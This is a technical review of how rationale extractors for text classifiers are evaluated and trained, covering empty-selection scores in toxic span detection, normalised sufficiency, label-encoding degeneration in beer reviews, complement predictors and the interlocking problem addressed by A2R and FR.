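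With the settings chosen for toxic posts alone, the word list had a recall of 9.1% on the competition's toxic posts and a score of 13.6. With the settings chosen for the combined score, its recall on those posts fell to 0.3%, but its score on them rose to 19.1, just below the 19.7 for a system that always selects nothing. Its combined score was 31.9, higher than six of the other ten methods, including a ready-made word list with a recall of 72.2%.

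A system that always selects nothing would have a combined score of 32.9, the harmonic mean of 19.7 and 100. Schouten and colleagues also ran a more realistic version of the test, in which a classifier first decided whether each post was toxic. In that version, the methods carried over from HateXplain and the ready-made word lists scored between 28.1 and 37.6. The researchers conclude that ready-made lists work best on unfamiliar data. The lists did come first in this comparison, but the best one scored less than five points higher than selecting nothing.

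### Other ways to score an empty selection

Changing the scoring rule replaces one problem with another. The table scores extractors A and B, and a system that always selects nothing, under five conventions. For the last row, suppose that every highlighted post has ten highlighted words and that an extractor selects either ten words or none. When it selects ten words from a highlighted post, six of them are correct.

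| Convention | A | B | Always empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both empty scores 1 | .48 | .44 | .20 |
| Both empty scores 0 | .48 | .24 | .00 |
| Skip posts without a highlight | .60 | .30 | .00 |
| Skip posts with an empty selection | .48 | .60 | undefined |
| Pool the words of all posts | .53 | .40 | .00 |

Giving a score of 0 when both the system and the annotators select nothing removes the reward for collapse, but it also denies systems credit for correctly leaving a post unhighlighted. A perfect system could score at most .80 on this data, and the score wouldn't show whether a system abstains when it should.

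Skipping the unhighlighted posts shows most clearly how well an extractor finds evidence. But A then loses no points for marking words in 20 posts where people marked none, so a second score is needed for those posts.

The fourth convention is dangerous because a researcher can adopt it by accident. *ToxiSpanSE* (2023), which looks for toxic language in comments on program code, points out that precision is undefined when a model selects nothing. If evaluation code drops undefined values before averaging, it leaves out every post on which the extractor selected nothing. B then scores .60 and beats A. *ToxiSpanSE* avoids this by defining precision and recall as 1 when both sets are empty and 0 when only one is. It also reports toxic and non-toxic comments separately, so correct abstentions on non-toxic comments cannot raise the score for toxic ones.

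Pooling adds up the selected, highlighted and correct words over all posts before computing a single F1. The posts contain 800 highlighted words. A selects 1,000 words, 480 of them correct, and scores $2\times480/(1000+800)=.53$. B selects 400 words, 240 of them correct, and scores .40. Empty selections add nothing to the score, and selecting words in unhighlighted posts lowers it. But posts with long highlights now count for more than posts with short ones, and correctly selecting nothing helps only by avoiding false positives.

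The competition's rule has remained in use. *You Only Prompt Once* (2023), a study of prompted language models, applies it unchanged. *MUTEX* (2026), which detects toxic spans in Urdu, also averages F1 over posts. It uses F1 rather than accuracy because a model that labels every word non-toxic can have high accuracy without finding any toxic spans. This is a good argument for pooled F1 but a weaker one for F1 averaged over posts. If a dataset includes posts with no highlighted spans, and an empty prediction on such a post scores 1, the same model still gets credit for those posts.

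### When an empty rationale looks sufficient

Deletion scores have a similar weakness. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) analyses a dataset in which annotators highlighted personal attacks in comments on Wikipedia revisions. A harmless comment has no attack to highlight, so its human rationale is empty or nearly so. On average, highlights cover 35% of the words in a comment that is an attack and under 5% in one that isn't.

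The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to classify complete comments, and then measured how its predictions changed when it received only the human rationale. They used ERASER's deletion scores with two changes: they counted negative differences as zero, and they subtracted sufficiency from 1, so that a high score is good for both. With $\hat y$ for the class the model predicts from the full text $x$, and $\alpha$ for the mask, sufficiency becomes

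$$\text{Suff}(\alpha)=1-\max\big(0,\;p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x,\alpha)\big).$$

Comprehensiveness, written $\text{Comp}(\alpha)$ below, also runs from 0 to 1.

RoBERTa had learned to predict "no attack" by default, even for an empty input. Deleting every word of a harmless comment therefore hardly changes the prediction. For the comment "makes sense . have a good one .", the empty rationale has a sufficiency of .971 and a comprehensiveness of zero. Across the dataset, sufficiency was higher for the "no attack" class than for attacks, although the "no attack" rationales contained almost no words.

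An extractor that collapsed on this data would benefit in the same way. Its empty selection would look nearly sufficient on every comment the classifier labels harmless, whether it had learned to abstain or the length penalty had simply outweighed the rest of the training loss.

### Correcting for the empty-input prediction

Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much the model's output changes when it loses the entire text. They call this the null difference:

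$$\text{NullDiff}=\max\big(0,\;p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x,0)\big),$$

where the mask 0 selects nothing. The normalised scores are

$$\text{NormSuff}(\alpha)=\frac{\text{Suff}(\alpha)-\text{Suff}(0)}{1-\text{Suff}(0)},\qquad \text{NormComp}(\alpha)=\frac{\text{Comp}(\alpha)}{\text{Comp}(1)},$$

clipped to stay between 0 and 1. Both denominators equal the null difference. Normalised sufficiency is therefore 1 minus the ratio of two drops in probability: the drop from keeping only the rationale, divided by the drop from keeping nothing.

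An empty rationale now scores zero, because the drop in probability from the full comment to the rationale is the same as the drop to an empty input. For the harmless comment above, both are .029. Now suppose the model gives a .95 probability of an attack from a full comment, .85 from the highlighted words alone and .05 from an empty input. The drops are .10 and .90, so normalised sufficiency is 1 − .10/.90, or about .89. If the probability is .35 with the highlighted words removed, comprehensiveness is .60 before normalising and .67 after.

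On the personal-attack data, normalising sufficiency reversed the order of the classes, with "no attack" rationales now scoring much lower than attack rationales. The "no attack" rationales were barely more informative than an empty input. This agrees with their low comprehensiveness, which the uncorrected sufficiency score had seemed to contradict.

Carton and colleagues ran the same comparison on five other datasets, and normalising did not remove every difference between classes. In FEVER, where the task is to decide whether a passage supports or refutes a claim, removing the rationale affected "refutes" predictions more than "supports" predictions. That gap mostly disappeared after normalising, so it came from the model's default answer. In film reviews and MultiRC, the negative class had more comprehensive rationales both before and after normalising, which a default answer cannot explain.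 A model's default answer also doesn't have to follow the class balance. E-SNLI has equal numbers of entailments, contradictions and neutral pairs, but RoBERTa still developed a strong preference for "neutral".

The correction becomes unreliable when the null difference is small. With a null difference of .02, a change of .01 in the model's output moves normalised sufficiency by half its range, and with a null difference of zero the formula is undefined. Carton and colleagues found an example in their simplest model, a logistic regression on film-review sentences. It often gave probabilities between .5 and .7, so its null differences were small, and its normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness were both very high.

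A score of zero also doesn't mean that an empty rationale is wrong. If a comment contains no attack, there may be nothing to select, and the best available explanation is that nothing in the comment moved the model from its default. A working extractor that returns nothing on such a comment gets the same corrected score as a collapsed one. The two behave differently on attacks, so the scores for each class need to be reported separately.

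### What to report alongside the average

The first figure to add is the empty rate, split by whether people highlighted anything. Extractor B selects nothing in 100% of unhighlighted posts, but also in 50% of the posts where people did highlight something. Schouten and colleagues did something similar in their error analysis. They marked the competition's posts using word-importance scores from a classifier trained on HateXplain, and found that 1,209 of the 1,710 errors were empty selections. The選selected share of each text is also worth reporting, because an extractor that picks one arbitrary word per post has an empty rate of zero.

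The mean score on highlighted items alone shows how well the extractor finds evidence where people agreed there was some. An extractor could raise this score by marking something in every item, so the score should be reported with the rate of empty selections on the other items.

An always-empty baseline belongs in the results table beside the random one. Its agreement scores can be computed without a model by counting the items that have no highlights. Its sufficiency scores require only one run of the classifier on the empty input, because that input gives the same probabilities for comparison with every text.

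## Beer reviews: labels passed through punctuation and position

Counting the selected words can reveal an empty rationale, but not one that encodes the label. Yu and colleagues called this encoding degeneration and proposed a test for it based on the complement, the words the extractor leaves out. In their beer-review experiments, an extractor that showed signs of encoding still placed 68% of its selected words inside the human highlights, nearly four times the rate for randomly chosen words.

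### A one-word code

Yu and colleagues illustrate the failure with an artificial rule, assuming that the full text always determines whether a review is positive or negative. The extractor selects only the first word of a negative review and only the last word of a positive one. The review "gorgeous amber colour with thick foam but it tastes sour" is positive about appearance, so the rule selects "sour". From the negative review "dull amber colour with thin foam but it tastes great", it selects "dull". "Dull" happens to be good evidence, but the rule would have selected any other word in the same position.

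The predictor receives the review with the unselected words blanked out, so its input shows whether the remaining word was at the start or the end, which is enough for perfect accuracy.

With $X$ for the text, $Y$ for the label, $R$ for the rationale and $z$ for the mask, the paper requires a rationale to be sufficient and compact:

$$p(Y\mid R)=p(Y\mid X),\qquad \sum_t z_t\le s,\qquad \sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|\le c.$$

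In words, the rationale must predict the label as well as the whole text does, with at most $s$ words and at most $c$ switches between selected and unselected words. The one-word rule meets these requirements. It fails only the further one that Yu and colleagues add, comprehensiveness. With $R^c$ for the complement,

$$H(Y\mid R^c)\ge H(Y\mid R)+h.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the words are known. For two equally common labels, it ranges from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (an even chance). The constant $h$ sets how much less informative the complement must be than the rationale. Under the one-word rule, the complement of the positive review is "gorgeous amber colour with thick foam but it tastes", which still contains everything the reviewer wrote about appearance. Both entropies are zero, so the condition fails for any positive $h$.

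These conditions concern how much any predictor could learn about the true label from each part of the text, unlike ERASER's deletion scores of the same names.

### A second predictor for the leftover words

Nobody can compute these entropies directly for real reviews, so Yu and colleagues estimate them by training networks. The ordinary predictor learns to predict the label from the rationale, and a complement predictor learns to do it from the leftover words. With $\mathcal L_p$ and $\mathcal L_c$ for their prediction losses, the extractor minimises

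$$\mathcal L_p+\lambda_g\max(\mathcal L_p-\mathcal L_c+h,\;0)$$

plus penalties for exceeding the limits on length and fragmentation. The second term vanishes once the complement predictor's loss is at least $h$ higher than the ordinary predictor's. Under the one-word rule both losses are close to zero, so the extractor incurs a penalty of about $\lambda_g h$. Selecting "gorgeous" and "thick foam" as well makes the leftover words less informative, which raises $\mathcal L_c$ and reduces the penalty.

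The extractor and the predictor still share a goal, but the extractor is penalized when the complement predictor succeeds. The paper calls this a three-player game. The researchers trained the extractor on the two predictors' accuracies instead of their losses, because a bounded reward made training more stable.

### An extractor that receives the predicted label

Yu and colleagues also built an "introspective" extractor to raise accuracy. An ordinary classifier first predicts the label from the whole review, and the extractor then receives both the review and the prediction. They expected this to worsen the problem of encoding, since the extractor already has a label and only has to pass it on.

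They tested it on a balanced set of reviews, labeled positive or negative by splitting the appearance ratings at 0.6. They tuned every model on predictive accuracy alone, without using the human highlights. The highlights cover about 18% of the words, so they measured precision with 10% of the words selected and recall with 20%. All figures are percentages.

| Extractor | Accuracy, 10% selected | Precision, 10% selected | Accuracy, 20% selected | Recall, 20% selected |
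|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 65.70 | 17.75 | 72.31 | 19.84 |
| Plain (Lei and colleagues) | 82.05 | 86.14 | 83.88 | 79.98 |
| Plain, with complement predictor | 83.45 | 86.54 | 84.25 | 85.16 |
| Label-aware | 87.10 | 68.37 | 87.50 | 59.63 |
| Label-aware, with complement predictor | 86.16 | 85.67 | 86.86 | 79.40 |

A classifier given the whole review was 87.59% accurate. The label-aware extractor was within half a point of that using a tenth of the words. Anyone choosing a model by accuracy would have chosen it, but its precision was 18 points below the plain extractor's. Adding the complement predictor restored nearly all of the lost precision and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

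Adding the complement predictor to the plain extractor barely changed precision but raised recall by five points. This is what one would expect if the plain extractor mostly selected real evidence but missed some of it.

The paper illustrates such a code with a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) mistakenly reports this illustration as a finding. The closest case in the original paper's results is a single printed negative review, which calls the beer "pretty gross" and compares it to swamp water. The label-aware extractor selected ". looks", "no" and "no". With the complement predictor, it selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

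*Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* says that biases from pretraining may help an extractor develop a code even without a label as input, because the extractor and predictor may already share associations that people would not notice. In 2025, *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* still treated degeneration as a problem to overcome in extractors built on pretrained language models.

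### Why the highlights gave only a weak warning

McAuley and colleagues had whole sentences labelled by topic, so the extractor only has to find the sentence about appearance, from words such as "colour" and "foam". Everything it selects in that sentence counts as correct, even a comma. An extractor that may be signalling the label can therefore still reach a respectable precision of 68%.

By a rough calculation, the label-aware extractor would reach its precision of 68.37% if about 62% of the words it selected were always in an appearance sentence and the rest fell at random, with 17.75% of those landing in one by chance. The words in the first group would not have to express an opinion.

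Another experiment in the paper suggests how such words could encode a label. The researchers trained the plain extractor on reviews of appearance alone, counting ratings above 0.5 as positive, and penalised it for selecting more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces. It tended to select colour words. From a positive review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it selected only "dark-brown/black color". Most descriptions of appearance begin with a colour, so an extractor could select some colours in positive reviews and others in negative ones. These words would have perfect precision when scored against the sentence highlights.

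The researchers call this a clue of degeneration, but it is not conclusive. Colour may have some real connection with the rating, in which case selecting it would be a poor explanation but not a code. Accuracy was 76.4% with the colour words, compared with 82.3% for the full text and 80.4% for the researchers' own method, which offers some support for their interpretation.

### Reviews that discuss only appearance

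Yu and colleagues built a second dataset in which topic could not guide the selection. They took reviews with headings such as "appearance:" or "a:", kept only the text between that heading and the next, and trained on 12,000 of these extracts. Because every word is about appearance, even a random selection would have perfect precision against sentence highlights, so they measured complement accuracy instead. For extractors trained without a complement predictor, they trained one afterwards that had no influence on the selections.

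They also ran the test on SemEval-2010 Task 8, where the model has to name the relation between two marked words in a sentence, such as cause and effect. Rationales averaged about eight words for the beer reviews and six for the relation task. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Extractor | Beer, from rationale | Beer, from complement | Relations, from rationale | Relations, from complement |
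|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text selected | 87.1 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 4.9 |
| Random words | 74.3 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| Plain | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| Plain, with complement predictor | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Label-aware | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| Label-aware, with complement predictor | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |

The label-aware beer extractor is the clearest case of encoding in the paper. The eight words it selected gave the same accuracy as the full text, but removing them lowered the complement predictor's accuracy by only 1.3 points, compared with 4.0 points for removing random words. The selected words were therefore less necessary for the prediction than random ones.

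Training against the complement predictor lowered complement accuracy from 85.8% to 73.6%, about the same as for the plain extractor. This undid the harm from giving the extractor a label, but chance is about 50%, so a good deal of evidence remained outside the rationale. The combined model was still more accurate than the plain one, at 85.3% against 81.4%.

High complement accuracy can also come from an extractor that is working properly. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, had independently developed a similar complement predictor to make an extractor highlight every personal attack in a comment instead of just enough to justify the decision. They realised that the blanks would reveal the label, because if the extractor selects insults, only attacks have blanks in their complements. They therefore sorted each training batch by label and, half of the time,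 gave a comment the mask of its counterpart at the other end of the list, so that the blanks no longer helped the complement predictor. With this training, recall against human highlights rose from .49 to .58 and token F1 from .49 to .53, while precision stayed at .48.

Yu and colleagues define the complement so that the blanks remain visible, so some of the 85.8% may reflect where the label-aware extractor removed words, not only the evidence it left behind. That would still suggest encoding, because the positions of eight removed words should reveal the label only if the selection depends on it. But a selection of real evidence can also depend on the label, for instance if praise tends to come earlier in a review than criticism.

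### What people could tell from the leftovers

Yu and colleagues also gave the complements to two evaluators who had not written the paper. The evaluators saw the appearance-only reviews with each selected word replaced by an asterisk, in random order and without knowing which model had selected the words. They first guessed the sentiment and then said whether the remaining text had been enough to judge by. The researchers asked for the guess first because they feared that people who could answer "unknown" straight away would do so to save time.

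The evaluators answered "unknown" for 54.0% of the complements from the label-aware extractor trained with a complement predictor and 43.5% of those from the plain extractor, a statistically significant difference. They guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time for the label-aware extractor and 63.5% for the plain one. On 50 examples that both evaluators judged, they agreed about the "unknown" answers 76% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

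These results support the claim that the full method leaves less evidence behind. They don't show how much of the improvement came from the complement predictor, because the full method also gives the extractor a label. The study also didn't include the label-aware extractor without the remedy, which showed the strongest signs of encoding. The evaluators didn't judge the selected words, so the study doesn't show whether those words made a good explanation.

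### What the theorem guarantees

Yu and colleagues prove that the extractor's loss reaches a global minimum when its word selection is sufficient, comprehensive and compact. If both predictors can learn the true probabilities, the prediction loss $\mathcal L_p$ equals $H(Y\mid R)$ and $\mathcal L_c$ equals $H(Y\mid R^c)$. The prediction loss is then lowest when the rationale is sufficient, the gap penalty is zero exactly when it is comprehensive, and the remaining penalties are zero exactly when it is compact. The printed proof gives the first two losses the wrong sign, but the argument works with the usual definition of cross-entropy.

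It also follows that if such a selection exists, every global minimum meets all the conditions, because the sum is lowest only when every term is at its lowest. Whether one exists depends on the text and the word limit. In AskUbuntu, a collection of technical questions where the task is to find similar ones, the evidence is spread over many words. With 20% of the words selected, the label-aware extractor with a complement predictor scored 48.55 on a ranking measure using the rationale and 48.37 using the complement. The researchers attribute the small gap to the number of informative words and to a training procedure that often stopped early.

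The choice of $h$ also matters. Suppose an extractor encodes the label perfectly, so that $H(Y\mid R)$ is zero, and a complement predictor is right 90% of the time on every kind of complement. The uncertainty about the label given the complement is then about 0.47 bits, so the selection passes with $h=0.4$ even though nearly all of the evidence is still in the complement. Also, a proof about global minima does not show that gradient training will reach one.

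Later comparisons found that the three-player model had little benefit on ordinary extractors. In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), which is mainly about predictors that adapt to a poor extractor, the three-player model had a token F1 of 68.2 for appearance, 66.7 for aroma and 50.3 for palate, compared with 72.8, 65.9 and 51.0 for the plain model. This agrees with the small change in precision that Yu and colleagues found for the plain extractor. These results aren't evidence against the three-player model as a remedy for encoding, because these extractors did not receive the label and the scores count any word in the right sentence as correct.

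A more serious problem appears when different aspects have similar ratings. In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained extractors on the beer reviews in which the ratings were most closely correlated. With ten words selected, the three-player model reached 77.55% accuracy on appearance, but only 15.84% of its words were in sentences about appearance. With thirty words, that share fell to 12.56%, against 26.26% for the plain model. If a beer that smells good usually looks good too, the sentence about smell helps predict the appearance rating. Leaving it in the complement raises complement accuracy, so the three-player objective favours selecting it.

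The same reasoning applies to punctuation. In another experiment, the researchers added commas and full stops to film reviews so that the added mark matched the label in 70% or 90% of the training cases. They did not test the three-player model in this experiment because, they argued, it would obviously have to select all the added punctuation. If they are right, a method designed to stop extractors from using punctuation as a code would force them to select it whenever it is correlated with the label.

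### Real evidence with a cue added

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, argue that an extractor can satisfy the comprehensiveness condition and still encode the label. In their example, the extractor selects the first word of a positive text and the first two words of a negative one. It could add this code to a full set of real evidence, and the predictor could use only the code. The rationale would then be comprehensive, and the real evidence would help disguise the code by making the selection look reasonable.

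The two ten-word reviews show how this could go unnoticed. The extractor selects "gorgeous" and "thick foam" from the positive review, and "dull amber" and "thin foam" from the negative one. All of these words are inside the human highlights, and most are good evidence, but the predictor may only be checking whether the second word of the review was selected.

A complement predictor could catch this cue if the blanks are visible. The second position is blank in negative reviews and filled in positive ones, so the complement reveals the label just as the rationale does. The same is true of any code that depends only on which positions the extractor selects, because the blanks record those positions. The objection applies again if training hides which positions are blank, as the mask swapping of Carton and colleagues does. Their procedure avoids penalizing an honest extractor whose blanks happen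 to reveal the label, but it also removes the penalty for a code based on position.

Some codes work even when the blanks are visible. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes four film reviews in which the word "The" secretly signals negation. The following version works the same way.

| Review | Label | Rationale | Complement |
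|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | positive | "good" | "The film was" |
| The film was not good | negative | "The", "good" | "film was not" |
| The film was bad | negative | "bad" | "The film was" |
| The film was not bad | positive | "The", "bad" | "film was not" |

The predictor treats "good" as positive and "bad" as negative unless "The" is also selected, in which case it reverses them. It gets all four labels right. Each complement occurs once with a positive label and once with a negative one, so no complement predictor can beat chance. Yet the extractor never selects "not", the word that reverses the meaning, and a text that contains "good" is as likely to be negative as positive. Wäldchen and colleagues expect text to be especially prone to this because words often change the meaning of other words, though they do not claim that it is likely in practice.

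Complement accuracy therefore detects evidence the extractor left out, provided that evidence is usable on its own. It does not show which of the selected words the predictor relied on. Finding that out requires changing the rationale itself, for example by removing "amber" from "dull amber" and checking whether the prediction flips.

### Making extractors compete over each class

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, tried to prevent encoding without using a complement predictor. For a given class, say "positive", their method trains one extractor to select evidence for that class from positive reviews and another to select it from negative reviews. A third network, the discriminator, is trained to tell which kind of review a selection came from. The first extractor is trained to make this easy, and the second to make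 it hard by producing selections that look as if they came from positive reviews.

Suppose that 95% of reviews in both classes contain a comma. If the first extractor always selects commas, the rival can do the same, and the discriminator learns nothing. But if "gorgeous" occurs in 20% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones, the rival can match it at most 2% of the time. In general, let $p_i$ be the share of positive reviews in which the first extractor selects word $i$, and $q_i$ the share of negative reviews that contain the word. The rival's best strategy is to select it in a share

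$$\min(p_i,\;q_i)$$

of negative reviews. The first extractor does best with words that are more common in positive reviews, and Chang and colleagues conclude that their method will not suffer from degeneration.

Their proof treats a review as an unordered set of words that occur independently within each class. It also assumes that each extractor selects words independently and that all the networks play optimally. An unordered set has no first or last word, so the proof's setup cannot represent the one-word code. The informal argument still applies to that code, since negative reviews also have a last word, which the rival could select. Wäldchen and colleagues object that real words are correlated and depend on context, and that the result gives no guarantee for networks that play less than optimally.

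The beer results do little to settle the matter. With about 10% of the words selected, Chang and colleagues' extractor had a precision of 76.2% for appearance and 56.6% for palate, slightly above the plain extractor's 72.0% and 53.1%. For aroma its precision was 50.3%, against the plain extractor's 70.5%, and a code hidden in the right sentence would have scored higher. Chang and colleagues suggest that the highlights are partly responsible for the low aroma score. Descriptions of aroma often mix praise and criticism, and the highlights cover both, while the extractor looks for only one. When it runs out of suitable words about aroma, it may take words with the right sentiment from other aspects.

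Wäldchen and colleagues use a similar contest to obtain a guarantee from measured error rates. A helpful extractor and a hostile one both send selections to a classifier, which doesn't know the source and may answer "don't know". Let $\epsilon_c$ be the classifier's failure rate on helpful selections and $\epsilon_s$ the rate at which the strongest possible hostile extractor can make it give the wrong label, each for the worse of the two classes. Now take a text with a helpful selection, and find another text that contains the same selected words. With equally common classes, the average probability that the two texts have the same label is at least

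$$1-\epsilon_c-\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c+\kappa\,\epsilon_s}.$$

The dataset's $\kappa$ is large when some group of features is spread over many texts in one class but concentrated in a few texts in the other. With both error rates at 5%, the guarantee is .90 for $\kappa=1$ and .71 for $\kappa=6$.

An invented set of 14 images shows why $\kappa$ is needed. One class has six images, each with a different fish, and one image with all six fruits. The other has six images, each with a different fruit, and one image with all six fish. Selecting a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second gives the right label for 12 of the 14 images, although each fish and fruit occurs once in each class. The complement test would miss this too, because the selection leaves nothing informative in those 12 images.

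$\kappa$ is difficult to calculate for real data. The only general limit on it is the number of selections that a text allows, which is about 145 for a single span of fixed length in a 145-word review. At that value, error rates of 5% would guarantee a probability of only .07. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which applies the same kind of contest to concepts instead of raw inputs, has the same limitation, because uninformative features can still pass both checks when $\kappa$ is large.

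## Predictors that adapt to a poor extractor and keep it poor

An extractor can also get stuck on poor evidence without using any code. The predictor learns only from the words the extractor selects. If the early selections are poor, the predictor learns to use them and stays bad at using anything else. A better selection then raises the prediction loss, and training pushes the extractor back toward the poor selections. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this interlocking.

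### How the two parts lock together

In the paper's example, the extractor must select one of two sentences in a text. Sentence 1 is the better evidence, but the extractor happens to start out selecting sentence 2 every time. The predictor trains on these selections and becomes fairly good at predicting from sentence 2. When the extractor then selects sentence 1, the predictor predicts poorly from it. Because the extractor learns from the predictor's loss, it becomes less likely to select sentence 1, and the predictor trains on that sentence even less.

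The paper illustrates this with made-up payoffs, shown here as losses.

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor selects sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Extractor selects sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome is a loss of 1, but an extractor and predictor that have settled at a loss of 2 can improve only if both change together. If only the extractor switches, the loss rises to 10, and if only the predictor switches, it rises to 20.

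### The shape of the loss

Let $\pi$ be the probability of selecting sentence 1. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is a weighted average of its losses on the two sentences, so it is linear in $\pi$. The predictor fitted to sentence 1 gives $\pi+20(1-\pi)$, and the one fitted to sentence 2 gives $10\pi+2(1-\pi)$. If these are the only two predictors and training always finds the better one, the loss is the lower of the two lines. It starts at 2 when $\pi=0$, climbs to about 7.3 at $\pi=2/3$, and drops to 1 at $\pi=1$. Gradient training moves downhill, so an extractor that starts at $\pi=0$ stays there.

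The general result works the same way. Let $L^*(\pi)$ be the loss after the predictor has adapted fully to the extractor's selection probabilities $\pi$. It is the minimum over many functions that are linear in $\pi$, and such a minimum is always concave:

$$L^*\big(\beta\pi+(1-\beta)\pi'\big)\;\ge\;\beta L^*(\pi)+(1-\beta)L^*(\pi'),\qquad 0\le\beta\le 1.$$

Mixing two selection strategies therefore never brings the loss below the average of their separate losses, and the loss tends to have its low points at the extremes, where the extractor always makes the same choice.

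Concavity allows traps but doesn't guarantee them, because a straight line is concave too. If one predictor could handle both sentences as well as two specialists could, the loss would fall steadily from 2 to 1 and the extractor wouldn't get stuck. A trap can form only if the predictor gets worse at one sentence as it fits the other, or if it adapts slowly. Selection can also mislead the predictor by biasing the sample it learns from, which the next section covers.

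### A2R: a second predictor with soft weights

The proposed remedy, A2R (attention-to-rationale), adds a predictor that reads the whole text with a soft weight on each part. Every sentence keeps some weight, so the predictor keeps learning about all of them. The paper proves that the loss is then convex, with no poor local minima to get stuck in, but only under strong assumptions about its curvature and about how much an outdated predictor raises the loss. Soft weights alone also make a poor explanation, because more text means more information and the loss is usually lowest when every part gets some weight.

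A2R therefore keeps both kinds of predictor. The extractor produces one set of weights. The attention-based predictor uses them to weight the full text, and the ordinary predictor receives only the highest-weighted part. With $\mathcal L_a$ and $\mathcal L_r$ for their prediction losses, and $\mathcal L_{JS}$ for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far their predictions differ, the training objectives are

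$$\text{extractor and attention-based predictor: } \mathcal L_a+\lambda\mathcal L_{JS},\qquad \text{ordinary predictor: } \mathcal L_r+\lambda\mathcal L_{JS}.$$

The ordinary predictor now affects the extractor only through the divergence term, not through its own loss. The attention-based predictor is dropped after training, so the final prediction still comes from the rationale alone.

On ordinary beer reviews, A2R raised token F1 from 65.9% to 70.0% for aroma and from 51.0% to 58.0% for palate, but barely changed it for appearance. The training records fit the interlocking account. In the first seven epochs, or passes through the data, the plain extractor selected the sentence about the beer's overall impression in more than 20% of the aroma and palate reviews. The researchers saw no such severe pattern for appearance.

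### Training the predictor on the wrong sentence first

The researchers also induced interlocking deliberately. The first sentence of a beer review is usually about appearance, and it contains the human highlight in only 0.5% of the aroma test reviews and 0.2% of the palate ones. They trained the predictor on first sentences alone to predict the aroma or palate label, for 10, 15 or 20 epochs. Then they added a new extractor and trained the two jointly.

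In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran the same test on a model whose extractor and predictor share a text encoder, the network that turns words into vectors. The table gives accuracy and token F1 in percent.

| Aspect, epochs of pretraining | Plain: accuracy | Plain: F1 | A2R: accuracy | A2R: F1 | FR: accuracy | FR: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 | 82.6 | 61.5 | 84.5 | 69.2 | 87.1 | 72.8 |
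| Aroma, 15 | 80.4 | 49.3 | 81.8 | 51.7 | 86.7 | 69.6 |
| Aroma, 20 | 76.8 | 11.0 | 80.0 | 46.3 | 85.5 | 70.6 |
| Palate, 10 | 77.3 | 5.5 | 82.8 | 45.5 | 75.8 | 57.7 |
| Palate, 15 | 77.1 | 1.3 | 80.9 | 27.7 | 81.7 | 54.5 |
| Palate, 20 | 75.6 | 0.6 | 76.7 | 0.6 | 83.1 | 52.9 |

After 20 epochs of pretraining on palate, the plain model selected the first sentence in every review. Its accuracy fell from 83.8% with normal training to 75.6%, and its F1 fell from 51.0% to almost zero. Even the 75.6% may mean very little, because 77.1% of the palate reviews in the development set that Liu and colleagues describe are positive. On a similar mix of reviews, a model that always answered "positive" would do slightly better.

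A2R did better than the plain model in every setting but the last, where it selected the first sentence in 97% of reviews. To find out why, the researchers removed the divergence term, leaving an extractor trained only through soft attention. In theory this version cannot interlock, but it failed too, with an F1 of 2.2%. They suggest that the pretrained predictor's gradients had become too small to be useful. They may be right, but the same problem could explain some of the plain model's failures, so the test doesn't isolate interlocking.

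FR held up best, and on palate its accuracy rose with longer pretraining while its F1 fell. The comparison with the other two models is loose because Liu and colleagues copied those results from the earlier paper, where the extractors selected whole sentences, whereas FR selects words. The pretraining also affects FR differently. Its predictor and extractor share an encoder, so training the predictor on first sentences also trains most of the extractor, which may then learn more easily because the encoder has already learned about sentiment.

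A second test in the A2R paper added a comma or full stop to the start of each review, chosen to match the label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time. This created a reason to select the first sentence even without pretraining. For aroma, the plain model's F1 fell from 63.4% at the weakest setting to 3.4% at the strongest, while its accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 83.3%. A2R's F1 was still 53.2% at the strongest setting.

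### FR: one encoder for both parts

FR, short for folded rationalization, changes the plain model slightly by using one encoder for both the extractor and the predictor. The encoder first reads the full text, and a linear layer turns each word's vector into a selection probability. The same encoder then reads the selected words, and another linear layer predicts the label. The predictor's encoder therefore trains on full texts as well as selections.

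With normal training, FR raised token F1 for aroma from 58.1% to 73.4%, and accuracy from 85.2% to 88.6%. F1 rose from 72.3% to 82.8% for appearance, but only from 65.5% to 67.0% for palate. The size of the aroma gain depends on the baseline. Sharing a three-layer encoder raised F1 from 63.7% to 74.9%, while sharing a five-layer encoder raised it only from 71.0% to 74.7%.

A2R did less well in these experiments than in its own paper. Liu and colleagues rebuilt it to select words and tested it on three aspects of beer reviews and three of hotel reviews. It beat the plain model on four of the six aspects, but on beer palate its F1 was 57.4%, eight points below the plain model's.

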